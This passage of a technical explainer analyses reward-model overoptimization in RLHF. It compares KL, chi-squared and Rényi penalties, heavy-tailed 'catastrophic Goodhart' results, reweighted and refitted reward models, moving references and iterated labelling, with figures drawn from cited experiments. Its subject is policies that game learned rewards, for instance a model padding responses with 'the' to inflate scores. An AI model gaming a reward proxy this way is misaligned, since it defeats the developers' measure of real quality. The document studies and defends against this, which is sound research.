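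Neither figure is safe for policies in general. Suppose the reward model overrates one kind of response by a full point, and that kind makes up one in 400 of its training responses. This alone produces a root-mean-square training error of 0.05. A policy that generates such responses 20% of the time, and keeps the relative frequencies of all other responses the same, has an average error of 0.2, although its KL divergence is only 0.70 nats.

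The bound also stops being informative at a fairly low KL divergence. Tang and colleagues assume scores between 0 and 1, so no error can exceed 1. With a training error of 0.05 and Gaussian log ratios, the bound passes 1 at 3 nats. Some PPO runs in the ensemble experiments went beyond 150 nats. For runs like those, the theorem describes how errors can grow but gives no useful guarantee about their size.

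A change of prompts also increases the error. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. If coding questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts and 50% of the prompts in use, the prompt factor is 1.67 even if the policy has not changed. A few prompts can also account for most of the drift. If a policy drifts by 5 nats on 1% of prompts, with Gaussian log ratios, and stays the same on the rest, its average KL divergence is only 0.05 nats, but its coverage coefficient is about 15.

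All of these calculations need the training error $\varepsilon$, which developers can rarely measure. It is the error in learned scores relative to true scores, but labellers only choose between pairs of responses. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that these choices do not usually reveal $\varepsilon$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if one response is better than another by 0.4 points, people prefer it 60% of the time. Distinguishing that preference from a tie by two standard errors takes about 100 labels on that one pair. Rare errors are harder to find. An error of 5 points on one response in 10,000 produces a training error of 0.05, and a test set of 1,000 responses would probably contain no such response.

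### Clipping the log ratio in the penalty

Training code estimates the KL penalty from the log ratios $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of sampled responses. A few extreme values can dominate the estimate, so some developers clip each log ratio to $[-\tau, \tau]$. This is separate from PPO's clipping, which applies to the ratio between the current policy and the policy that sampled the responses.

For rewards between 0 and 1, the clipped log ratios keep each response's contribution to the objective within an interval of length $1+2\beta\tau$. Tang and colleagues use this to bound the sampling error for $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it is no more than

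$$(1+2\beta\tau)\,\alpha, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2nK}}.$$

Clipping also changes the objective. The resulting bias is at most $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\max(|\ell|-\tau,\,0)]$, a bound that does not depend on $n$ or $K$. In the three-response example, clipping at $\tau = 1$ lowers response C's log ratio from 1.61 to 1. As the developer samples more responses, the estimated KL divergence then converges to 0.23 nats instead of 0.54.

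A small increase in $\tau$ raises the noise bound at a rate of $2\beta\alpha$ and lowers the bias bound at a rate of $\beta P(|\ell|>\tau)$. The best threshold makes these rates equal, so it clips a fraction $2\alpha$ of the responses. With four responses per prompt and 95% confidence, that fraction is 14% for 1,000 prompts and 1.4% for 100,000.

This rule is better suited to measuring the objective than to restraining a policy. With fewer than 20 prompts and the same settings otherwise, it sets $\tau$ to 0, which removes the KL penalty. Clipping also limits the penalty on the responses for which the reward model has the least data. At $\tau = 1$, a response that has become a million times more likely, with a log ratio of 13.8, receives no larger a penalty than one that has become three times more likely.

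### Heavy-tailed errors

Even an exact KL penalty can fail if the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if such rewards have a finite mean, there are policies with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

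Their construction is simple. Choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$, keeping everything else in proportion. Rewards above the threshold are worth at least $t$, so the average rises by about $c$ or more. If $\bar F(t)$ is the old probability of exceeding $t$, the KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

For a heavy tail, $\log(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the required KL divergence goes to zero as the threshold $t$ rises. The table compares a power law, $\bar F(x) = x^{-3}$ for $x \ge 1$, with an exponential tail, $\bar F(x) = e^{-x}$, for $c = 10$.

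| Tail | Threshold | New probability of exceeding it | Rise in average reward | KL(new, old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1,000 | 1% | 15 | 0.15 nats |
| Power law | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 15 | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 9.9 nats |
| Exponential | 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10 | 10 nats |

The construction carries over to language models because a model that generates one token at a time can represent any distribution over whole responses. If the true reward is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence leaves its average almost unchanged, so the apparent gain is almost entirely error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

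The theorem shows that such policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues note that training does not necessarily produce them. A maximum response length bounds both the rewards and the importance weights, but the rewards can still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether training could find such a policy by training a model with 1 billion parameters by PPO, using a reward model as the true reward. They added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared, and adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a divergence of 0.5. The proxy reward passed a billion as the responses filled up with "the". They point out that capping the reward would have prevented this. However, a cap is a drawback where extreme outcomes matter. For example, if a trading agent's rewards are capped, all losses beyond the cap receive the same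 penalty.

### What light tails guarantee

For light-tailed rewards, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result: a small KL divergence allows only a small change in the average. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a formula for rewards that are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with some variance $s^2$. The formula applies equally well to the error:

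$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e]\big| \le \sqrt{2s^2\,\text{KL}(\text{new},\text{old})}.$$

The OpenAI scaling laws also measure distance as $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. Mroueh argues that with sub-Gaussian rewards, no algorithm can make the average reward grow faster than $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$.

With $s = 0.05$ and a tolerance of 0.2, the formula allows 8 nats of drift, compared with 1.39 under the chi-squared bound. However, $s$ can be much larger than the standard deviation of the errors. In the example where one response in 400 is overrated by a point, the standard deviation is 0.05, but the smallest valid $s$ is 0.29, which lowers the limit to 0.24 nats. A developer would have to know about the rare error to choose the right $s$.

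A bounded error does not guarantee that the true reward will rise. Kwa and colleagues need stronger assumptions for that. They assume that the proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is an error independent of it, that $V$ and $X$ both have light tails, and that $V$ has no upper limit. The true reward of the best KL-penalised policy then grows without limit as the penalty coefficient goes to zero, so weaker penalties lead to better policies and overoptimization never happens.

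Independence makes this easy to see. The best policy's weights are proportional to $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, and the first factor favours responses with a high true reward whatever the errors are. (The tails must also be thinner than an exponential's, since otherwise no best policy exists at small $\beta$.)

Gao and colleagues observed in their experiments the decline that this theorem rules out. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happened because errors and true rewards are not independent in real reward models. They also show that a natural weaker assumption, that the error averages zero at every level of true reward, is not enough to rule out the decline. In their counterexample, the true reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors, with a standard deviation of 2, only on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. Most of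 the very highest scores therefore belong to mediocre responses, so strong selection on the score brings the average true reward back to zero.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores were close to normally distributed, as were Starling's scores for the Llama responses. The distribution of Starling's scores for random tokens was ambiguous.

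Sampling rarely reaches the far tail of the reward distribution, so the search for high-scoring inputs also used an optimisation method designed for jailbreaks. The highest-scoring input it found scored 2.2377 but had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama. For a policy that produces this input 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama, the KL divergence is 0.01 × (1,339.70 + ln 0.01) = 13.35 nats.

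The paper gives this policy's gain in reward as 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329) and reports the result as 0.02571, but the expression equals 0.0190. A plus sign would give the reported figure, so the base model's average reward may have been −0.3329. The conclusion is the same either way, because a gain of about 0.02 points is tiny for a KL divergence of 13 nats. Keeping only the best 1.6 in every million Llama responses would produce the same KL divergence and very probably a much larger gain.

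These tests are reassuring, but they cover only two reward models and one search method, and they do not measure the errors directly because that would require the true reward. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes common open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts. The heavy-tail theorem therefore looks more like a warning about unusual reward functions than an explanation of ordinary overoptimization.

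### The case for a chi-squared penalty

KL divergence penalizes each response in proportion to the log of its weight, while chi-squared divergence penalizes it in proportion to the weight itself. A response that has become a million times more likely counts as 13.8 under KL and as 1,000,000 under chi-squared. In the power-law rows of the table, the KL divergence falls from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats as the threshold rises, while the second moment of the weights rises from 100,000 to 100 million. A chi-squared penalty would therefore prevent this way of raising the reward if the rewards have finite variance.

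Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, use the penalty to derive a stronger guarantee. Let $C = 1+\chi^2$ be the second moment of a policy's weights, which they also call a coverage coefficient. A reward model with training error $\varepsilon$ can overrate the policy by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. If the objective subtracts $\beta C$, the part of the overrating that the penalty fails to cover is

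$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C}-\beta C \le \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

however far the policy drifts. A KL penalty can't keep up in this way. With Gaussian log ratios, the possible overrating is $\varepsilon e^{\text{KL}}$ and the penalty is only $\beta\,\text{KL}$.

It follows that the trained policy is nearly as good as any other policy that the data cover well. If another policy has coverage coefficient $C^*$, the trained policy's true average reward can be lower by at most

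$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*} + \beta C^* + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4\beta},$$

which comes to $2\varepsilon\sqrt{C^*}$ at the best $\beta$. With a training error of 0.05 and the new policy from the three-response example as the other policy, this is 0.17. Theorists call this a single-policy guarantee, because it depends on how well the data cover one good policy. Methods without it generally need data that cover every policy they might choose.

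Huang and colleagues also bound $\varepsilon$ in terms of the number of comparisons. To do so, they assume that the model can represent the optimal policy exactly, which in their setting amounts to assuming that a perfect reward model is available. The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the true reward. When $R$ is 5, this factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for choosing between penalties than for choosing a sample size.

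Huang and colleagues propose a penalty that adds a chi-squared term to the KL term, and they illustrate the difference with an example. Half of the reference policy's responses are a safe answer worth 0.5. One rare response is worth 1, another is worth 0, and everything else is worth 0. If each rare response has a probability of 1 in 2,000, there is a 14% chance that neither appears in a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, and the reward model can then easily confuse them. If it does, a policy with only a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.05$ chooses the worthless rare response 96% of the time and earns 0.02 on average. With the chi-squared term added, the policy chooses that response 0.5% of the time and earns almost 0.50.

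A larger KL coefficient would avoid most of this loss. At $\beta = 0.15$, the KL-penalised policy earns 0.47. Huang and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that the KL penalty can fail at every coefficient.

Their method, χPO, is DPO with the weight plus the log ratio in place of the log ratio alone. They tested it on the Reddit summarisation data with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GPT-4o to compare the summaries with a baseline.

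| Coefficient $\beta$ | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The large differences in the lower rows arise partly because the methods are compared at the same $\beta$. At a given $\beta$, χPO applies a stronger penalty because it adds a chi-squared term to DPO's KL term, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference policy. At each method's best setting, the difference is 0.7 percentage points, which is smaller than the standard errors. The experiment supports χPO as the safer choice for someone who might set the coefficient too low or train for too long, but it gives little reason to expect better results from χPO when both methods are well tuned.

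### Penalties based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a chi-squared penalty without assuming a known training error. They start from the correlation $\rho$ between proxy and true rewards on the old policy's behaviour. If $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ are the changes in average reward from the old policy to the new one, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the old policy, then

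$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\Big(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\text{new},\text{old})}\Big).$$

If the true reward for response C in the three-response example is 0 instead of the learned 2, the correlation is 0.49. The proxy average rises by 0.7 points, and the formula implies that the true average falls by at most 0.114; it actually falls by 0.1. A developer who knew the correlation would see that the proxy gain was too small, at this distance, to guarantee any real improvement.

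The formula suggests subtracting $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the proxy reward, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework. The correlation is easier to estimate than the worst errors because it requires expensive, accurate scores for only a sample of the old policy's responses. The estimate can still be off if the sample misses rare errors.

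In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, a larger reward model supplied the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave a median of 16.81 over five runs, and the best chi-squared penalty gave 16.94. This difference of 0.13 is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, though the chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Both results use the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which would be harder to identify for a developer who cannot measure the true reward.

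Their other environments suggest that, for agents that take many steps, the choice of what to penalise matters more than the choice between chi-squared and KL. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes in the choice of action at each step gave scores of −74,800 with chi-squared and −73,400 with KL, both slightly worse than the starting policy's −72,600. Penalising changes in the combined distribution of states and actions gave −47,600 with chi-squared and −48,900 with KL. Small changes in dose added up to very different glucose levels, which a penalty on individual actions largely missed. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that writes a single response, but they differ when a model uses tools or holds a long conversation.

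### Recent comparisons and the practical case for KL

Zhang and colleagues compared KL with Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and $\log(1+\chi^2)$ at order 2. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and used a stronger reward model as the gold reward. The original proxy scores looked light-tailed, so they made the scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of 6 to 10 while keeping their signs. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes the extreme scores much larger. Under KL, the gold reward did not rise steadily with the proxy reward. At higher orders, the gold and proxy rewards moved together more closely.

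The experiment used a coefficient of 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so the higher orders also penalised the same drift more heavily. Some of the improvement may come from the heavier penalty, as in the χPO comparison.

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) also reports an advantage for a mixed penalty. Its two algorithms came closer to the optimal policy with a mixture of KL and chi-squared than with KL alone, which agrees with the paper's theoretical analysis. None of these results shows that a chi-squared penalty clearly beats a well-chosen KL penalty when a language model trains against an ordinary reward model.

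KL divergence is also much easier to measure accurately than chi-squared divergence. If a policy is 5 nats away and its log ratios are Gaussian, they have a standard deviation of 3.2, so 1,000 responses are enough to estimate the KL divergence to within about 0.1 nats. The chi-squared divergence depends on the average weight of those responses, which a few enormous weights dominate, so estimating it to within 10% takes about 2.2 million responses. A training batch would usually contain none of the responses with enormous weights, so a chi-squared penalty would be too small in most updates and huge in a few.

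Long responses make the problem worse because second moments multiply across tokens. KL divergence adds across tokens, so training code can penalize each token separately. Even a harmless change can have a huge second moment: the earlier policy that settled on one spelling in 50 places has a KL divergence of 35 nats and a second moment of about $10^{15}$. A chi-squared penalty would need an extremely small coefficient to allow this change, and it would then do little to stop the policy from producing one overrated response in a thousand.

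## Retraining the reward model as the policy moves

A developer can let the policy move and update the reward model to match, instead of using a penalty to keep the policy near the responses that the reward model learned from. The update can use the old labels, with more weight on pairs that the current policy would be likely to write, or new labels on the current policy's responses. Some methods move the reference policy forward at the same time, which makes it harder to tell what caused an improvement.

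### Why unlimited old labels are not enough

In the three-response example, suppose response A contains no illustrations of its point, B contains one and C contains two. People like one illustration but find two tedious, so the true scores are 0, 1 and 0. A reward model that can only count illustrations gives scores of 0, $\theta$ and $2\theta$, and training has to find the best $\theta$.

| Pair | Share of old policy's pairs | Share of new policy's pairs | Chance that people prefer the response with more illustrations |
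|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 40% | 12% | 73% |
| A and C | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| B and C | 8% | 30% | 27% |

The remaining pairs contain the same response twice and teach the model nothing.

With unlimited pairs from the old policy, the loss is lowest at $\theta = 0.34$, because comparisons of A with B dominate. On the new policy's pairs, the loss is lowest at $\theta = -0.14$, so more old labels would only bring the estimate closer to 0.34. Only a reward model flexible enough to fit the true scores would avoid this problem.

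The wrong fit can reverse the direction of training. The new policy's responses contain 1.3 illustrations on average, so B's advantage, $\theta(1-1.3)$, is −0.10 with the old fit and +0.04 with the new one. Only the new fit makes B, the best response, more likely. But the new fit is useful only near the current policy. It ranks A above B, and B's advantage turns negative again once the average drops below one illustration. A model this simple needs to be refitted repeatedly, and the policy should not move far on any one fit.

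### Reweighting the old pairs

Ackermann and colleagues proposed off-policy corrected reward modelling, which refits the reward model for the current policy without any new labels. The probability of a labelled pair is the product of the probabilities of the prompt, the two responses and the labeller's choice. Dividing its value under the new policy by its value under the old one gives

$$w(x,y_w,y_l) = \frac{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)}{P(x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)\,P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

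The prompt's probability cancels if the prompts come from the same source. The probability of the labeller's choice cancels because a preference between two texts doesn't depend on which policy wrote them. In the table, a pair of B and C gets a weight of 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, which raises its share from 8% to 30%. Multiplying each pair's loss by its weight moves the best $\theta$ from 0.34 to −0.14.

Overlap is worse for pairs of responses than for single responses. The two responses are independent draws, so for any one prompt the ESS fraction for pairs is the square of the fraction for single responses. With Gaussian log weights, that makes it $e^{-4\text{KL}}$ instead of $e^{-2\text{KL}}$. The language model experiments used 278,496 labelled pairs, which would have an effective sample size of about 5,100 after 1 nat of drift, 93 after 2 nats and 2 after 3 nats. The policies in those experiments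 drifted by tens of nats.

The error bound has the same weakness. Let $W$ be the largest pair weight, $C$ the largest possible loss on one pair and $N$ the number of pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the weighted reward model's expected loss on the new policy's pairs exceeds that of the best available reward model by at most

$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

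Here $\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily the candidate reward models can fit random noise in $N$ pairs. Both terms shrink as $N$ grows, so the weighted fit approaches the best one, which unweighted training generally does not. But both terms also grow in proportion to $W$, and if $W$ doubles, keeping the second term the same size takes four times as many pairs.

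With 278,496 pairs, 95% confidence and scores between −1 and 1, the second term is $0.011W$. When $W$ is about 63, this term reaches 0.69, which is the loss from giving both responses in every comparison a 50% chance of being preferred. A pair exceeds that weight if each of its two responses has become eight times more likely, since $8 \times 8 = 64$. The theorem therefore supports reweighting after small drifts, but it gives no useful guarantee after large ones.

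### From two dimensions to language models

Ackermann and colleagues first tested the method on a problem small enough to plot. The policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward is a surface with many local peaks. The reward model is a network with only four hidden units, so it can't represent the whole surface. With a single reward model, PPO increased the true reward at first, but the true reward then fell as the reward model ranked the policy's samples less accurately. Refitting the reward model with full importance weights after every 200,000 samples brought the policy close to the optimum in three rounds.

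Overlap is unusually good in this problem because the initial policy is a wide bell curve whose density at the corners of the square is still about 1/25 of that at the centre. Every region a later policy might visit therefore already contains many labelled points.

For language models, refitting after every update would be too slow, so each round was one refit followed by PPO on 100,000 responses. At the start of each round, the current policy became the reference policy for the KL penalty, and the network that predicts the average reward was reset. An 8-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human raters, as in the gold-reward design. The table gives the percentage of summaries that this model preferred to the reference summaries.

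| Policy | Ordinary training | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B (three seeds) | 62.9 | 71.4 | 73.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5 | 87.7 | 89.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 47.3 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 64.9 | 78.6 | 79.8 |

Ordinary training used PPO for every policy except the largest, which used GRPO. The gains were smaller on chatbot instructions, from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia 1B after three rounds and from 66.1% to 69.5% for Qwen. When GPT-4.1 nano both labelled the pairs and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. In a single run of five rounds, most of the improvement came early, and the last round added 0.5 points. Each refit took 52 minutes, compared with 169 minutes for a round of PPO.

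These improvements are substantial and appear with two judges and two model families. It is harder to tell whether the importance weights caused them.

### What the weights contributed

The full weights would have been far too uneven, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001. This alone reduces a weight of about $10^{43}$, which corresponds to a log ratio of 100 nats, to $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.1. Before this step, they also replaced each weight $w$ with $w/(0.9+0.1w)$, which can't exceed 10. By this formula, a pair's final weight can't exceed $10^{0.001} = 1.0023$, however much more likely the pair has become. A pair with a log ratio of −100 nats still has a weight of about 0.90.

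Flattening the weights changes which policy the reward model is fitted to. With the power alone, the weighted pairs represent a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}^{0.999}\,\pi_{\text{new}}^{0.001}$. In the three-response example, this policy produces response C 10.02% of the time, compared with 10% for the old policy and 50% for the new one, and the best $\theta$ is still 0.34. The theorem that the method converges to the best reward model for the current policy doesn't cover this version.

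The appendix justifies the power of 0.001 on the grounds that the chatbot responses had 106 tokens, so this power "approximately uses the geometric mean of the token-wise density ratios". An exact geometric mean would need a power of 1/106, or 0.0094, which is about nine times larger. Even that power would flatten the weight heavily, turning a log ratio of 100 nats into a factor of 2.6.

A more useful test in the appendix varied the power in single runs of two rounds without the cap. Powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At a power of 0.03, the same log ratio of 100 nats gives a factor of 20. If the weights were responsible for the gain, strengthening them this much should have had a clear effect, but the win rates show no trend, and the differences among the four look like noise between runs.

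A separate ablation, also with one seed, tested parts of the method. PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and resetting the value network and optimiser raised this to 60.0%. Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model gave 67.5%, and the full two-round method gave 68.6%. The moved reference alone accounted for 7.9 points of the 9.0-point gain over PPO. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between seeds, which had a standard deviation of 2.9 points for the two-round method in the main experiment.

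Three rounds reached 71.7%, so refitting may have helped somewhat, but not necessarily because of the weights. A refitted reward model starts from a new random output layer, so it may not share the accidental errors that the policy has learned to exploit. Ensembles help for the same reason. Refitting with equal weights would separate the two explanations, but the ablation did not include such a run.

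In the experiments, refitting after every 100,000 responses worked better than refitting after every 25,000 or 50,000. This also fits the theory poorly, because frequent refits should work best if the main benefit is correcting for drift. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the newly reset value network gives poor advantage estimates at first, and that these take up too much of a short round.

### Moving the reference policy

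A follow-up by some of the same researchers dropped the importance weights. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept one reward model throughout and reset the reference to the current policy at regular intervals. They tuned the penalty coefficient separately for fixed and moving references.

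| Task and policy | Win rate, fixed reference | Win rate, moving reference |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| Chatbot instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Chatbot instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Chatbot instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

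The first row is further evidence that the moving reference produced most of the earlier gain on summaries. The chatbot rows show that a moving reference does not help on every task.

Moving the reference weakens the penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. If that policy becomes the new reference, the next optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}$. After $i$ rounds, the optimum is the same as with the original reference and a coefficient of $\beta/i$. On the summaries, however, no fixed coefficient matched the moving reference. Lowering the coefficient to $\beta/i$ in round $i$ helped but did not match it either. In the gold-reward experiments described earlier, changing the coefficient only moved the policy along one curve, so a moving reference might have been expected to do the same.

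The proposed explanation is based on where the policy ends up rather than how far it moves. At the start of each round, the reward rose quickly and the gradient became large. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank. The reward model's loss on pairs from the current policy, labelled by the gold model, also fell, so the reward model became more accurate for that policy even though its parameters had not changed. Training seems to have moved the policy from sharp peaks in the learned reward to flatter areas.

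Sharp peaks are suspicious because similar responses get very different scores there. If the learned scores of two similar responses differ by 2 points while their true scores differ by at most 0.5, the reward model's expected loss on that pair must be at least $2(\sigma(2)-\sigma(0.5))^2 \approx 0.13$ higher than a perfect model's. The full argument assumes a policy that chooses continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so it applies to language models only by analogy. A reward model could also have broad, flat regions where its scores are wrong. Still, penalizing the squared gradient beat both kinds of KL penalty on the chatbot task, with a win rate of 59.2% for the 3-billion-parameter policy.

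Moving the reference also makes the usual KL reading misleading, because it covers only the current round. If the scores are normally distributed and each round reaches its optimum, the distance from the label policy grows with the square of the number of rounds. A run that moves 2 nats in each of three rounds then ends up 18 nats from the label policy, although the KL in the penalty never exceeds 2. Anyone who moves the reference should therefore also measure the distance from the label policy.

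### Labelling the current policy's responses

New labels can cover responses that are rare in the old pairs. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured the effect of collecting new labels over four rounds. In each round, they sampled pairs from the latest policy on 1,000 instructions, labelled them with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 or 160 million. They ran most configurations with eight seeds. The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so the policies could drift very far.

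In the first round, the gold reward collapsed to negative values beyond about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances with every method of combining the preference data when training restarted from the initial policy. The gap between proxy and gold rewards narrowed from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

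Comparing three ways of choosing the training labels helps separate the effect of their age from the effect of their number. Training only on the latest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, prevented the collapse, so newer responses helped even without more labels. A fixed-size sample from all rounds did about as well or slightly better. Using every comparison collected so far gave the highest gold reward, with the largest advantage between 50 and 200 nats. By the fourth round, this method used four times as many comparisons. The fixed-size sample also drew from all rounds but did worse, which suggests that quantity explains much of the advantage.

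Keeping old pairs also makes the illustration-counting model more stable. If it is fitted only to pairs from the latest policy, it can swing between favouring more illustrations and favouring fewer. It settles at $\theta = 0.06$, almost no preference, when fitted to equal numbers of old and new pairs. That is still a poor reward model, but it no longer pushes the policy to an extreme. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports similar evidence for language models, using a method that updates the two models in turn. The policy did better when the reward model learned from both first-round pairs and comparisons of the updated policy with its predecessor than when it learned from either alone.

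Wolf and colleagues also combined reward models instead of data, by averaging their scores, averaging their parameters or taking the lowest score. With the smaller reward models, averaging scores or parameters did about as well as using the latest model alone. By the fourth round, using the mean or minimum score of the larger models gave results close to those from pooling all the data.

The most reliable approach was to restart every round from the initial policy. When training continued from the latest policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Those policies had lost much of their variety, so later training had few different outputs to learn from. Starting from a point between a round's initial and final parameters gave steady improvement, but the worst runs did not recover.

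This seems to contradict the reweighting experiments, where each round continued from the last policy and did well. The results may differ because the policies here were already more damaged. The reweighting experiments used a coefficient of at least 0.05 and drifted by tens of nats, while the policies here could drift by hundreds. The two coefficients apply to different reward models, so their ratio is only a rough guide. A better reward model can redirect a policy that still produces varied responses, but it has little to reward once the policy has collapsed.

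### When new labels reinforce a mistake

Labelling new responses corrects a reward model only if it can represent the correction and the pairs reveal the mistake. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, study the first condition. Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed during each policy update, although the policy's responses will soon become its training data. The complete gradient has a second term for this effect. For a reward model trained with squared error, a simplified version of the term adds

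$$-\gamma\,\big(r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r(x,y)\big\|^2$$

to the reward for a response, where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\phi$ denotes the reward model's parameters and $\gamma$ sets the strength. This lowers the reward for overrated responses, particularly those whose scores would change most after one more training example.

In a ten-dimensional test, policies trained without this term approached the best action and then drifted away, even though the reward model kept receiving accurate scores for the policy's latest actions. The drift was more common when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and larger reward models greatly reduced it.

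The evidence from language models is weaker. In practice the true reward is unknown, so one variant estimates the error from the change in a response's score between two successive reward models. With a 1-billion-parameter policy, this variant won 242 comparisons against standard training, lost 201 and tied 374. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. A variant that used the true preferences won 440 and lost 256, but it selected responses using information that standard training lacked.

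The second condition fails when every response has the same flaw. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) retrained a reward model after its labels had taught a policy an unwanted bias. It added GPT-4.1's rankings of four responses to each of 2,560 new prompts, then trained again from the initial policy. Later rounds suppressed the bias, but the win rate also improved less. Almost all of the latest policy's responses already had the bias, so few new pairs favoured a biased response over an unbiased one. Likewise, if both responses in a pair had a flaw that labellers dislike, the choice between them would give no information about that flaw, so it helps to include responses from older policies.

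### How many new labels an audit needs

Checking a reward model takes far fewer labels than retraining it. Suppose that the reward model agrees with people on 75% of held-out pairs from the label policy, and that a developer wants to know if agreement has fallen to 65% on the current policy's pairs. If the 75% is known precisely, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall needs

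$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75\times 0.25}+0.84\sqrt{0.65\times 0.35}}{0.75-0.65}\right)^2 \approx 124$$

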